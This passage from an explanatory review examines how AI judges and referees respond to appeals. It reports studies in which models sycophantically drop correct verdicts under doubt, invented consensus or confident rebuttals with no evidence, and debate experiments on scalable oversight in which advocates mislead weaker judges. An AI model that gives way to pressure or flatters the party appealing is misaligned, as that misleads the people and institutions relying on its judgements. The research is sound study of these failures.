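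Appeals to experts lowered agreement with human preferences the most, to 48%. In the control, they lowered it only from 63.7% to 60.5%, and the other challenges did not lower it.

Dutta and Moharir give each experiment a robustness score, which was 0.51 for the main experiment and 0.90 for the control. A judge loses points whenever it changes a verdict, and loses more if it moves towards the response that the message favours. A judge that never changed a verdict would therefore get a perfect score of 1, no matter how many of its verdicts were wrong.

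The researchers also compared the judges' explanations before and after a reversal and found little in common. They take this as a sign that the judges were rationalising a change they had already made. But a judge that had noticed a real mistake would also need new reasons, because it would now be defending the other response.

In a further test, the judges faced three challenges in a row on 59 verdicts. The share of verdicts that differed from the original was 10% after an expression of doubt, then 39% after an appeal to experts, and finally 19% after a challenge with reasons. Nearly half of the verdicts changed at some point, so the final result depended partly on when the conversation stopped.

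### Ten rounds of pressure

The Meta study *Jagged Judges* continued the pressure for ten rounds and used newer models. Its nine judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, decided whether chatbot responses were safe, whether texts were toxic, whether a person or a machine had written a passage, and whether responses to political questions hedged or refused. The judges used both a two-way verdict and a five-point scale, which made 14 tasks in all.

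The researchers first measured how often verdicts changed for no good reason. They repeated the request, added random characters to it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average across these tests, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

They then tried four kinds of scripted pressure, always against the original verdict: an expression of doubt, a counter-argument, an expert's opinion and an invented consensus of reviewers. They repeated each for ten rounds and also ran a version that mixed all four. Under adaptive pressure, a second model read the conversation and wrote each new message in response to the judge's last reply. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original after one round and after ten.

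| Pressure | Two-way verdict, round 1 | Two-way verdict, round 10 | Five-point scale, round 1 | Five-point scale, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counter-argument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert's opinion | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

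The five-point figures are lower partly because the researchers counted a score as changed only if it moved by at least two points, so a move from 4 to 3 did not count.

The paper's summary gives higher figures, 25–71% for scripted pressure and 62–91% for adaptive pressure. The scripted range matches the results for the most effective combination, invented consensus on two-way verdicts. Across all the scripted pressures and both scales, the average for a task could be as low as 2%. In the adaptive range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuader models changed it. That is a fair measure of the risk from a party that can make several attempts, but a single persuader changed only about half of the verdicts. After ten rounds, adaptive pressure was only 5 to 11 points more effective than repeating the invented consensus.

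Repeating a counter-argument or an expert's opinion nine more times added only four to seven points, so the judges mostly avoided the compounding error described earlier, in which a judge gives each repetition fresh weight. Adaptive pressure became more effective with further messages, perhaps because the party answered the judge's latest reasoning each time. Limiting the number of replies would therefore protect a judge more against a party that adapts than against one that repeats itself.

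Firmness in the first round may also be a poor guide to firmness later. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) challenged chat models with philosophical arguments against holding any firm position. Of the four models they tested over several turns, Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often to a single challenge. When a second argument followed, its position worsened in 32% of cases, the highest rate of the four. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that has held firm has more room to get worse and less room to recover.

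### Differences between judges

The judges in *Jagged Judges* differed much more under pressure than in the tests with trivial changes. Averaged over all six kinds of pressure, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, though it had been the least consistent model under trivial changes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the most consistent, kept only 51%, and GPT-5 kept 42%.

The three firmest judges, Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also the only three that used extended reasoning, working through a problem before replying. Differences between companies could explain part of this, but the ordinary version of Grok-4.1 kept only 65% of its verdicts, 16 points fewer than the reasoning version. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded well to challenges when it redid the calculation. Firmness alone does not show good judgement, though,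 and the Meta researchers do not separate each model's good changes from its bad ones.

A judge may also have to hear an appeal from a copy of itself. When Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the persuader, it changed 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of those by other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19% of its own verdicts and 36% of those by other companies' models. This difference may mostly reflect how the two models behave as judges, since Opus changes its verdicts easily and Grok-4.1 Reasoning does not. The experiment gives no clear evidence that models are especially good at persuading themselves.

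As in Huang and Zhang's experiment, a judge's response to one kind of pressure was a poor guide to its response to another. Whether doubt changed a verdict was only loosely related to whether an invented consensus did. But a judge that was weak against a particular kind of pressure on one set of items was usually weak against it on the others, so a full test on one task can show which kinds to watch for on other tasks. It can't show how often the judge will give way, because that rate varied too much between tasks.

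The researchers measured all these rates on items they had mostly chosen for difficulty. To test the effect of that choice, they repeated one safety task with 100 randomly chosen items. Scripted pressure then changed 12–20% of verdicts, compared with 18–29% on the difficult items. Adaptive pressure changed about 70% on both sets, so verdicts on easy items were little safer from a persistent persuader, at least on that task.

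The figures also depend on how researchers decide whether a judge has changed its verdict. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5 extracted the verdicts from the replies. A person checked 100 conversations and mostly agreed with it, though the paper gives no agreement rate. The choice of grader can matter a great deal. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran the earlier sycophancy test SycEval on 400 exchanges, a GPT-4o grader flagged 93 as sycophantic, while a newer grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, flagged 40 of the same exchanges. Human annotators also disagree. In Au and Noronha's study, two annotators agreed in only 70% of 30 cases on whether a model had given way. A two-way verdict is easier to read than a shift in a philosophical position, so the problem is probably smaller in the Meta study.

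### Which way the verdicts moved

Five of the six datasets in *Jagged Judges* had correct labels, so the researchers could see whether changing a verdict improved it. Between 56% and 63% of changes under scripted pressure, and 70% under adaptive pressure, moved the verdict away from the correct label. Only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure showed a statistically significant tendency towards the correct label. The researchers conclude that judges' sycophancy consistently outweighs accurate reassessment.

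The figures do support the claim that pressure lowered accuracy overall, since more changes did harm than good. They do not show whether the judges could tell good challenges from bad ones. That depends on how accurate the judges were beforehand. If h is the share of changes that did harm, and a, t and f have their earlier meanings, then

t/f = [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)].

The table applies this to two-way verdicts. A ratio of 1 means that the judge gave up right and wrong verdicts equally readily.

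| Accuracy before the challenge | t/f if 60% of changes did harm | t/f if 70% of changes did harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The paper does not report the judges' accuracy before the challenges. The only such figure, 60%, comes from an invented example in an appendix. The same results could therefore come from judges that were worse than random at recognising their mistakes or from judges that were quite good at it.

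The three exceptions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two of them involved one safety dataset on the five-point scale, where at least 93% of the changes moved towards "safe". If the judges had been too strict on those items, any general drift towards leniency would have corrected errors, whether or not the judges recognised a good argument. In one of these exceptions, only 3.4% of verdicts changed, or about 31 out of 900. With so few changes, a 61% share of corrections would not be statistically significant unless the test counted the same change in several rounds.

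The direction of drift depended on the form of the verdict. When the judge changed its verdict on the same items, two-way verdicts tended to become stricter and scores on the five-point scale more lenient. The researchers suggest that a judge can soften its view gradually on a five-point scale but not in a two-way verdict. An institution that switched from pass-or-fail to marks out of five might therefore find that appeals made its verdicts more lenient instead of stricter.

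Neither study compared sound arguments with unsound ones. The challenger argued against the verdict whether it was right or wrong, and nobody checked the quality of the arguments. Most of the tasks also left the judge little to verify. Verdicts changed most when the task was to identify who wrote a passage, which a judge can't establish by rereading it. The studies therefore show how judges respond to advocacy, but a judge might respond much better to a party that pointed out a specific error.

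### A test that reports both kinds of error

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) provide the missing accuracy figures, though for models answering questions instead of judging. They gave four models 200 problems in mathematics and reasoning, and after each answer either expressed doubt or flatly said that it was wrong, without offering an alternative. Their counts give the true and false reversal rates and the break-even accuracy.

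| Model and challenge | True reversal rate | False reversal rate | Break-even accuracy | Right before (of 200) | Right afterwards (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, doubt | 23% | 1% | 95% | 169 | 174 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, contradiction | 35% | 8% | 81% | 169 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2, doubt | 9% | 54% | 14% | 133 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2, contradiction | 16% | 23% | 42% | 133 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, doubt | 14% | 7% | 68% | 131 | 132 |
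| Claude Sonnet 4.5, contradiction | 16% | 71% | 18% | 131 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout, doubt | 9% | 8% | 53% | 73 | 79 |
| Llama 4 Scout, contradiction | 14% | 19% | 42% | 73 | 77 |

Gemini responded to doubt much as a good judge should, correcting seven of its 31 mistakes and changing two of its 169 correct answers to wrong ones. When contradicted, it corrected more mistakes but also made many more, and ended up slightly less accurate. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with almost the same accuracy, but doubt halved GPT-5.2's number of correct answers and left Claude's almost unchanged. Contradiction hurt Claude's accuracy much more.

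Accuracy after a challenge can be misleading. Llama's accuracy rose when it was contradicted, even though it was more likely to abandon a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. This happened because only 73 of its initial answers were correct, so it had few correct answers to abandon.

The true reversal rates are low partly because the problems had many possible answers, so a model could swap one wrong answer for another. Break-even accuracies below 50% in this table therefore don't indicate that the models favored wrong answers.

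### Why stated confidence failed as a warning

Asking the judge how confident it is would be an easy way for an institution that hears appeals to identify fragile verdicts in advance, but it did not work in Dutta and Moharir's study. Their judges never reported confidence below 70, so a filter for verdicts below that level would have caught none. Average confidence fell from 89 to 82 under pressure, and confidence fell in 81% of reversals. A drop in confidence could therefore help someone reviewing a reversal afterwards, but it comes too late to predict one.

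In other experiments, even this later signal was missing. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested models on spatial and physical reasoning, found that a model could abandon a correct answer after the same assertion was made three times, while its stated confidence barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's average confidence changed by more than 0.08 in any condition. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and a model persuaded by its opponent often became more confident than before.

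Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. A model gained that many points if the answer was right and lost them if it was wrong. They describe the total as a measure of calibration, meaning how well confidence matches correctness. Gemini scored highest, with 13,795 points, but the score depends heavily on accuracy. Gemini got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by reporting 100 every time. Its high score therefore does not show that it reported lower confidence when it was wrong.

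The same calculation is more favourable to GPT-5.2 and Claude, which both scored well above what they could have earned by reporting the same confidence throughout. GPT-5.2 must have averaged at most 71 on its wrong answers and Claude at most 76, and both must have reported higher confidence on their right ones. Their confidence therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet these two models abandoned more correct answers than the others did. Apparently, a model can abandon a correct answer even when its reported confidence gives some indication that the answer is right.

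Confidence is sometimes useful. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models misleading material that conflicted with what they knew. Models were more likely to follow the material when they were less confident, even after allowing for how well known the subject was. This relationship held weakly for a Gemini model that gave the top confidence score 91% of the time. But Claude's confidence scores varied more with how the instructions framed the task than with what the model knew. A developer would need to test whether a judge's confidence predicts anything under the instructions it will receive.

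### Agreement among judges as a better warning

*Jagged Judges* found a more useful signal in the verdicts that the nine models gave before any pressure. The larger the majority on an item, the less often the models changed their verdicts on it under pressure.

The researchers measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, −1 if they are exact opposites and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring the sign, the average correlation was 0.59 for the size of the majority, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency when it repeated a verdict and 0.37 for its consistency when two arguments swapped places. The correlation with the size of the majority had the expected direction in all 84 combinations of task and pressure, though its strength ranged from almost nothing to 0.86.

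Dutta and Moharir found a similar pattern with only two judges. In the main experiment, challenges changed 43% of verdicts on the 83 pairs where the judges had agreed and 75% on the 17 where they had disagreed. A small panel may therefore be enough to identify some fragile verdicts and help an institution decide which cases need closer review.

A split panel is also a sign that the original verdict may be wrong, like the disagreement among loan models described earlier, so instability on such an item is less worrying than on one where all nine judges agreed. But even a unanimous verdict can be wrong, because nine models trained on similar data can share a mistake.

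Verdicts are also less stable on items that human annotators disagree about, which suggests that some of the instability comes from the items themselves. In one safety dataset, all three annotators agreed on some labels and only two agreed on others. An invented consensus changed 27% of binary verdicts on the unanimous items and 37% on the others. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since more than a quarter of verdicts changed even where the annotators all agreed. The researchers did not test people with the same ten rounds of pressure, so nobody knows whether human judges would have changed their verdicts less often.

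Some contested items may have no correct verdict. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) study AI judges on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, choosing only cases in which at least one human judge dissented. They treat the dissent as a sign that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. True and false reversal rates have no meaning for such cases, so they measure how much the outcome depends on which advocate wrote the arguments. The same problem affects the hardest items in the Meta study, where a label may record only what most annotators thought.

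## Rebuttals in peer review, before human and AI referees

Peer review has a similar difficulty, because competent referees often disagree about whether a paper deserves publication. Machine-learning conferences nevertheless decide on thousands of papers a year, and they routinely let authors reply to criticism. Several referees each review and score the paper. The authors answer in a rebuttal, each referee may then change the score, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews before the final decision. A rebuttal is therefore an appeal made before the verdict is final. Most of the legal rules described earlier require new evidence or a specific error for an appeal, but authors can file a rebuttal without either. The referees who wrote the criticisms also read the rebuttal.

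### What happens to scores after a rebuttal

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, rebuttals and decisions, even for papers it rejects. Its website shows only each referee's latest score, so Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, used the first scores, which they had saved when the reviews came out in 2024 and 2025. Their records cover more than 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews.

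In 2025 referees left 75% of scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered about 1%. In 2024 they left 81% unchanged and raised 17%. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which on ICLR's scale at the time (1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10) meant moving from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it.

Kargaran and colleagues ranked all papers by average score before and after the rebuttals. Nearly 20% of the papers that started in the top 30%, roughly the share that ICLR accepts, had dropped out of it by the end and been replaced by others. From this they estimate that about 20% of accepted papers probably benefited from higher scores after a rebuttal. Rank is only a stand-in for acceptance, since area chairs don't simply follow the average. Unlike a successful exam appeal, which takes nothing from other students, a successful rebuttal usually pushes another paper down because a conference has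 limited places.

*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports a similar rate of change, with 29.7% of overall scores in its own collection of reviews changing after the rebuttal. Of the half-point changes, 65.6% crossed a boundary that could alter the recommendation. This may be because authors and referees put most of their effort into borderline papers, or because most scores lie near a boundary to begin with.

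### Evidence, vagueness and other referees' scores

Kargaran and colleagues also examined what the authors had written, using GPT-4o to label the exchanges on a sample of 4,000 papers. For each criticism, the model recorded whether the authors had answered it, whether they agreed with it, and how they answered. An answer counted as evidence-backed if it offered support such as a new experiment, further analysis, a citation or technical details of the method. It counted as vague if it repeated earlier claims, praised the paper in general terms, evaded the point, promised unspecified improvements, or agreed or disagreed without giving a reason. The labels matched human ones 81% of the time, though that check covered only ten papers.

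They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether a referee would raise, keep or lower a score. The table gives some of its coefficients for raised scores. A positive coefficient means a raise was more likely. The features are on a common scale, so the coefficients' sizes are roughly comparable.

| Feature | Coefficient for a raised score |
|---|---|
| The referee's own first score | −1.01 |
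| Average first score from the other referees | +0.55 |
| The referee's first score for the paper's contribution | +0.28 |
| Evidence-backed answer | +0.23 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement (a kind of vague answer) | +0.19 |
| Details of the method (a kind of evidence-backed answer) | −0.15 |
| Vague answer | −0.29 |

Evidence-backed answers were associated with higher scores, and vague or defensive ones mostly with unchanged scores. The other referees' scores were a stronger predictor than either. Their coefficient also barely changed when the team repeated the analysis ten times, while those for evidence and vagueness varied a good deal.

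Two of the subtypes seem to have coefficients with the wrong sign. Since a bare "we agree" also counts as a vague answer, its positive coefficient probably means only that it did less harm than other vague answers, perhaps because conceding a fair criticism reassures a referee more than evading it. Technical details may likewise have persuaded referees less than new experiments did.

Kargaran and colleagues stress that all of these are correlations. Researchers with good papers usually have more evidence to offer, so their scores might have risen whatever they wrote in their rebuttals. A low first score also has more room to rise. GPT-4o labelled whole conversations, which could include messages from a referee who was already satisfied, and this may have biased how it labelled the authors' answers. There was no control group of referees who received no rebuttal or could not see the other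 reviews.

The labels also don't show whether the authors were right, because an answer can cite an experiment without addressing the criticism, and a vague answer can defend a sound paper against a mistaken criticism. The records therefore can't show how often reversals were correct or mistaken.

Authors can also promise evidence instead of supplying it. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI in research, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report an audit of ICLR 2025, where authors made an average of 11.8 promises per paper during the rebuttal and left about a quarter unfulfilled in the final version. A referee who raises a score in return for a promise is relying largely on the authors' word, because the conference decides before anyone can check whether they kept it.

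### Agreement without new information

Referees who see each other's reviews can bring their scores closer together without learning anything about the paper, and area chairs often encourage them to reach a consensus. Kargaran and colleagues also report that many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release. If the timestamps are right, few of those changes can have been responses to a rebuttal.

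Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that in 2025 referees raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below a submission's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least as far above. As with exam appeals, authors have no motive to dispute a score that is too generous. When one referee scored a submission well below the others, the conference accepted it 53% of the time if that referee later raised the score and 19% of the time otherwise.

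To isolate the effect of this pattern, the team built a simulation from the real first scores. Each simulated paper had a known quality, defined as what its referees' judgements had in common. Each simulated review then received a new score, drawn from the final scores of real reviews that had started at the same score and about as far from the other referees' average. The simulated referees therefore changed their scores much as real referees did, but without learning anything new about the papers.

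| ICLR 2025 | Before | After, simulated | After, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two referees of the same paper | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% | 61.3% | 57.7% | Unknown |

The simulation reproduced about 60% of the real gain in agreement, yet it selected worse papers. Only about a third of the papers that moved onto the list belonged there, compared with half of those they displaced. The simulation left out everything a referee might learn from a rebuttal, so it doesn't show that real rebuttals do harm. It does suggest that they have to correct a fair number of mistakes just to offset the damage this pattern of changes would otherwise do, but we can't tell from the public scores how many they correct.

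Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment at another large conference, NeurIPS, which sent 882 papers to two independent committees. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. If discussion had brought each committee much closer to a paper's real merits, the correlation should have risen more.

### Confident rebuttals before AI referees

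With AI referees, researchers can control what the rebuttal contains. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, randomly selected 100 papers from ICLR 2025, 25 from the rejected papers and 25 from each of three grades of accepted ones. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 each reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 10. Each then received a computer-generated rebuttal that confidently contradicted its criticisms but offered no new evidence.

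Gemini raised its scores by 0.42 points on average and GPT by 0.65, and neither lowered any. Wang and colleagues put the share of scores that rose at 81% in their text and 89% in a figure caption. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best accepted ones.

The experiment compared the new scores only with the first ones, not with scores the referee gave after a neutral message, so the invitation to rescore may account for some of the rise. But Dutta and Moharir's judges changed none of their verdicts after a neutral invitation to reconsider.

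The harm would depend on how a conference used the scores. If every author sent such a rebuttal and every score rose by half a point, the ranking would stay the same. The rebuttals would do harm if only some authors sent them, or if acceptance depended on a fixed score, since a small increase could then get a paper just below the cutoff accepted.

The ICLR records suggest that human referees respond to evidence, and the experiment shows that these two AI referees respond to rebuttals that contain none. This doesn't establish a difference between human and AI referees, because the records include no test of how people would have reacted to the same confident, empty rebuttals. The experiment also included no sound rebuttals, so it can't show whether the AI referees would have responded more strongly to good ones. A half-point rise for an empty rebuttal would look like a modest weakness if a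 sound one had raised scores by two points, but if a sound one had also raised them by half a point, the referees would have been ignoring the content.

The frequencies are also hard to compare. Gemini's scores rose by 0.53 points on average over all cases, and they rose in some 80–90% of them, so a typical rise was about 0.6 points. Human referees at ICLR could not make such a small change, because the smallest step on their scale was a whole point, and a referee who had given a 3 had to go up to 5 or leave the score alone. Human referees who raised their scores in 2025 did so by 1.7 points on average. Over all reviews, including those with unchanged scores, human scores rose by 0.37 points, not far below the rise in Gemini's. Human referees may well have softened slightly in many cases where their scores stayed the same.

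### Rebuttals that cite evidence

An earlier experiment comes closer to making the missing comparison. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had an open-weight OpenAI model review 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers and recommend acceptance or rejection. The model refereed in several styles, including a "theorist" looking for formal rigour, a "pedagogical" referee looking for clarity and an "empiricist" looking for sound experiments. In some runs, another AI agent wrote a rebuttal, and the referee then reconsidered. The rebuttal had to cite either the referees' own claims or published literature, so it had more substance than the ones in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

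The referees became more lenient towards good and bad papers alike. Sahu and colleagues report how often each referee agreed with the conference before and after the rebuttal. They label two columns as error rates, but the numbers fit their accuracy figures only as success rates, meaning the share of papers the conference accepted that the referee also accepted, and the share it rejected that the referee also rejected. The table uses that reading to estimate how often rebuttals overturned wrong and correct rejections. It treats the conference's decision as the right answer and assumes that no rebuttal turned an acceptance into a rejection.

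| Referee | Wrong rejections overturned | Correct rejections overturned | Break-even accuracy | Share of rejections already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 50% | 35% | 59% | 77% |
| Pedagogical | 54% | 44% | 55% | 67% |
| Empiricist | 51% | 44% | 54% | 66% |

All three referees gave up wrong rejections at 1.2 to 1.4 times the rate of correct ones, close to the ratios for the judges in the multiple-choice and chatbot experiments described earlier. That difference was too small to help, because the referees' rejections were already more accurate than the break-even level. Hearing rebuttals therefore lowered their agreement with the conference by about eight or nine percentage points. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, perhaps because the model took the rebuttals to come from human authors.

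The design still leaves the main question open, because the researchers didn't sort the rebuttals into sound and unsound ones, and a rebuttal with a citation can still be unsound. The small advantage for wrong rejections might reflect better rebuttals for better papers, or the referees may have been less sure about rejecting those papers. The author agent also couldn't run new experiments, which referees often ask for. The conference's own decisions are a noisy standard. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, a second set of referees would have accepted only about 54% of the 2025 accepted papers again.

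A better test would use criticisms already known to be right or wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that could supply the correct ones. The researchers inserted errors into published papers to see whether an AI system would find them. A criticism of an inserted error is known to be correct, so a referee who withdrew it after a rebuttal would be wrong to do so. Researchers could add criticisms known to be mistaken and answer both kinds with the best available defence. Giving the same cases to human referees would show whether they are better than AI referees at resisting rebuttals that are confident but empty.

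Some designers have limited how much a rebuttal can achieve. *LLM-REval* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated conference in which three AI referees score a paper, read a rebuttal and score the paper again. The final decision depends on the average score across the stages, so the first scores still count after the referees revise them, which reduces the effect of sound and empty rebuttals equally.

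### How authors can contest an AI review

Biswas and colleagues report that, for its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and human committee members made every decision.

Authors need some way to correct such reviews. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews as better than human ones at finding technical errors, but also as somewhat more likely to contain them. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), authors could rebut an AI review as they would a human one. The AI system did not update its review in response, but human referees could consider the reply in their discussion. Authors could also flag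 major problems in a comment that only senior committee members would see.

The AI reviewer never saw the appeal, so a confident author could not persuade it. This resembles the European rule that platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone. But a false criticism stays in the record unless a human referee reads the reply and discounts the criticism.

Some authors also had no chance to reply, because AAAI reviewed papers in two phases and only authors whose papers reached the second could respond. Senior members could read the AI review when deciding which papers to promote, so a mistaken criticism could contribute to a rejection before the authors could answer it. The survey suggests that this was uncommon but not negligible. Among committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

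Other conferences have focused on referees who use AI to help write their reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes two sets of rules at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one banning AI and the other allowing it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 authors who were also referees had broken the rules they had agreed to. Rejecting the papers punishes those referees but doesn't in itself correct the reviews they wrote.

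ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires referees to disclose any use of AI and to submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. Referees can face penalties for falsehoods that a model introduced. The policy does not set out a separate procedure for authors to contest an AI-assisted review. Senior chairs may compare the original assessment with the final text, but authors don't get to see the original, so they can't cite a mismatch in a rebuttal.

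## Debate experiments, where the party faces an opponent

A referee who reads a rebuttal hears from the authors, and nobody else is assigned to answer them. In the experimental version of this arrangement, called consultancy, one advocate argues for an answer before a judge who knows less. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the same position. In debate, a second advocate argues for the opposite answer. As described earlier, economic theory does not guarantee that competition between parties will lead an unsophisticated judge to the truth, so experiments have to test whether an opponent makes an appeal safer.

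These experiments only partly resemble appeals, because most of the judges gave no verdict before hearing the arguments. The results are therefore better evidence of how well judges choose between two claims than of how readily they abandon a verdict of their own.

### The original proposal and the usual protocol

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, two equally capable systems expose the flaws in each other's arguments so that a weaker judge can pick the right answer. The hope is that each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

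In the original scheme, the judge settled the whole dispute by ruling on only one small part of it. In most later experiments, the judge reads the whole exchange. Anthropic (2023) expected this change to make the process less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others perhaps impossible.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the advocates, not the judge, could read the story.

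1. The researchers assign one answer to each of two copies of a model.
2. Both copies write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, with quotations from the story.
3. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if it matches exactly. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations.
4. The advocates read each other's arguments and write again, for three rounds in all.
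5. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

In consultancy, the single advocate had 300 words a round, to keep the total length the same, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers ran every question twice, once with the advocate defending the right answer and once with the advocate defending the wrong one. The table shows how often judges chose correctly when GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, wrote the arguments.

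| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 48% | 60% |
| One advocate | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing advocates | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the story itself got 92.5% right.

A judge that always believed the single advocate would have scored 50%, because the advocate was wrong half the time. A judge's score exceeds 50% by half the gap between how often it believes a right advocate and how often it believes a wrong one. The model scored 54%, so it believed right advocates only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For the human judges, the gap was 56 points.

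### More persuasive advocates

Khan and colleagues also made their advocates more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 32 versions of each argument and letting another model pick the most convincing. With two advocates, this made judges more accurate, because the selection helped the advocate with the right answer more than its opponent. Judges became less accurate when there was only one advocate, and the researchers suggest this is because models trained to be honest are poor liars at first, so selection improves their false arguments more. A party can use the same method by drafting many appeals and submitting the best one, and the result suggests that this is more dangerous when no opponent answers.

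Much of the judges' accuracy came from the verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only arguments, judges became less accurate in both set-ups. When they left only the quotations, judges did better than with both, so the advocates' own words, on balance, helped the wrong side. Without verified evidence, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Even with the marks in place, some model judges believed unverified quotations despite instructions to ignore them.

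Much of debate's advantage here may therefore come from the second advocate supplying evidence that the first would rather leave out. The human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. With one advocate, judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from an advocate defending the wrong answer. With two, they usually erred because the advocate for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

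The human judges' confidence was also a useful sign of whether they were right. Discarding debate verdicts held with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. The model judges were overconfident throughout.

### When the advocate chooses its side

People usually appeal because they think the verdict was wrong, so an advocate with an assigned answer is a poor model of someone who appeals. Kenton and colleagues came closer by examining cases, across nine sets of questions, where the advocate, Gemini 1.5 Pro, defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. It was right on 88% of reading questions, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

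Kenton and colleagues found that when this advocate argued alone, it convinced judges as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so a judge's agreement carried no information about the answer. An advocate that had chosen a wrong answer also fooled judges more often than one that had been assigned a wrong answer. The researchers think this is because an advocate that chooses for itself is wrong mainly on hard questions, which the judge also struggles with. If so, experiments with assigned answers understate the danger from a party that is sincerely mistaken.

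When the advocate faced an opponent, judges followed it slightly less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advocate is right, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| | Right advocate believed | Wrong advocate believed | Accuracy if 84% of advocates are right | Accuracy if 25% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
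| Advocate alone | 90% | 90% | 77% | 30% |
| With an opponent | 80% | 50% | 75% | 58% |

The Gemini advocates in the experiment were mostly right, and overall accuracy on the reading questions was higher without an opponent. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with or without an opponent, and weaker judges did worse with one. Parties who appeal are probably right much less often than these advocates were. If so, an opponent would help more in appeals than these overall results suggest.

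The results are less encouraging when debate is compared with a judge answering alone. On the reading questions, where the judge could not see the article, debate improved accuracy for all but the weakest judge. But when judges could see everything the advocates saw, debate gave them a small advantage or none, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse judging a debate between copies of itself than answering alone. An AI judge hearing an appeal can normally see the work in question, so it is in the position where debate helped less.

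A judge can miss a good objection. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing advocate had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent should be especially useful against the kind of argument described earlier, whose 200 steps include a false one that a judge is unlikely to find. If the opponent can point to the false step, the judge only has to check that one. But Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how an advocate can build a long argument, called an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the opponent cannot locate either. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be able to say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

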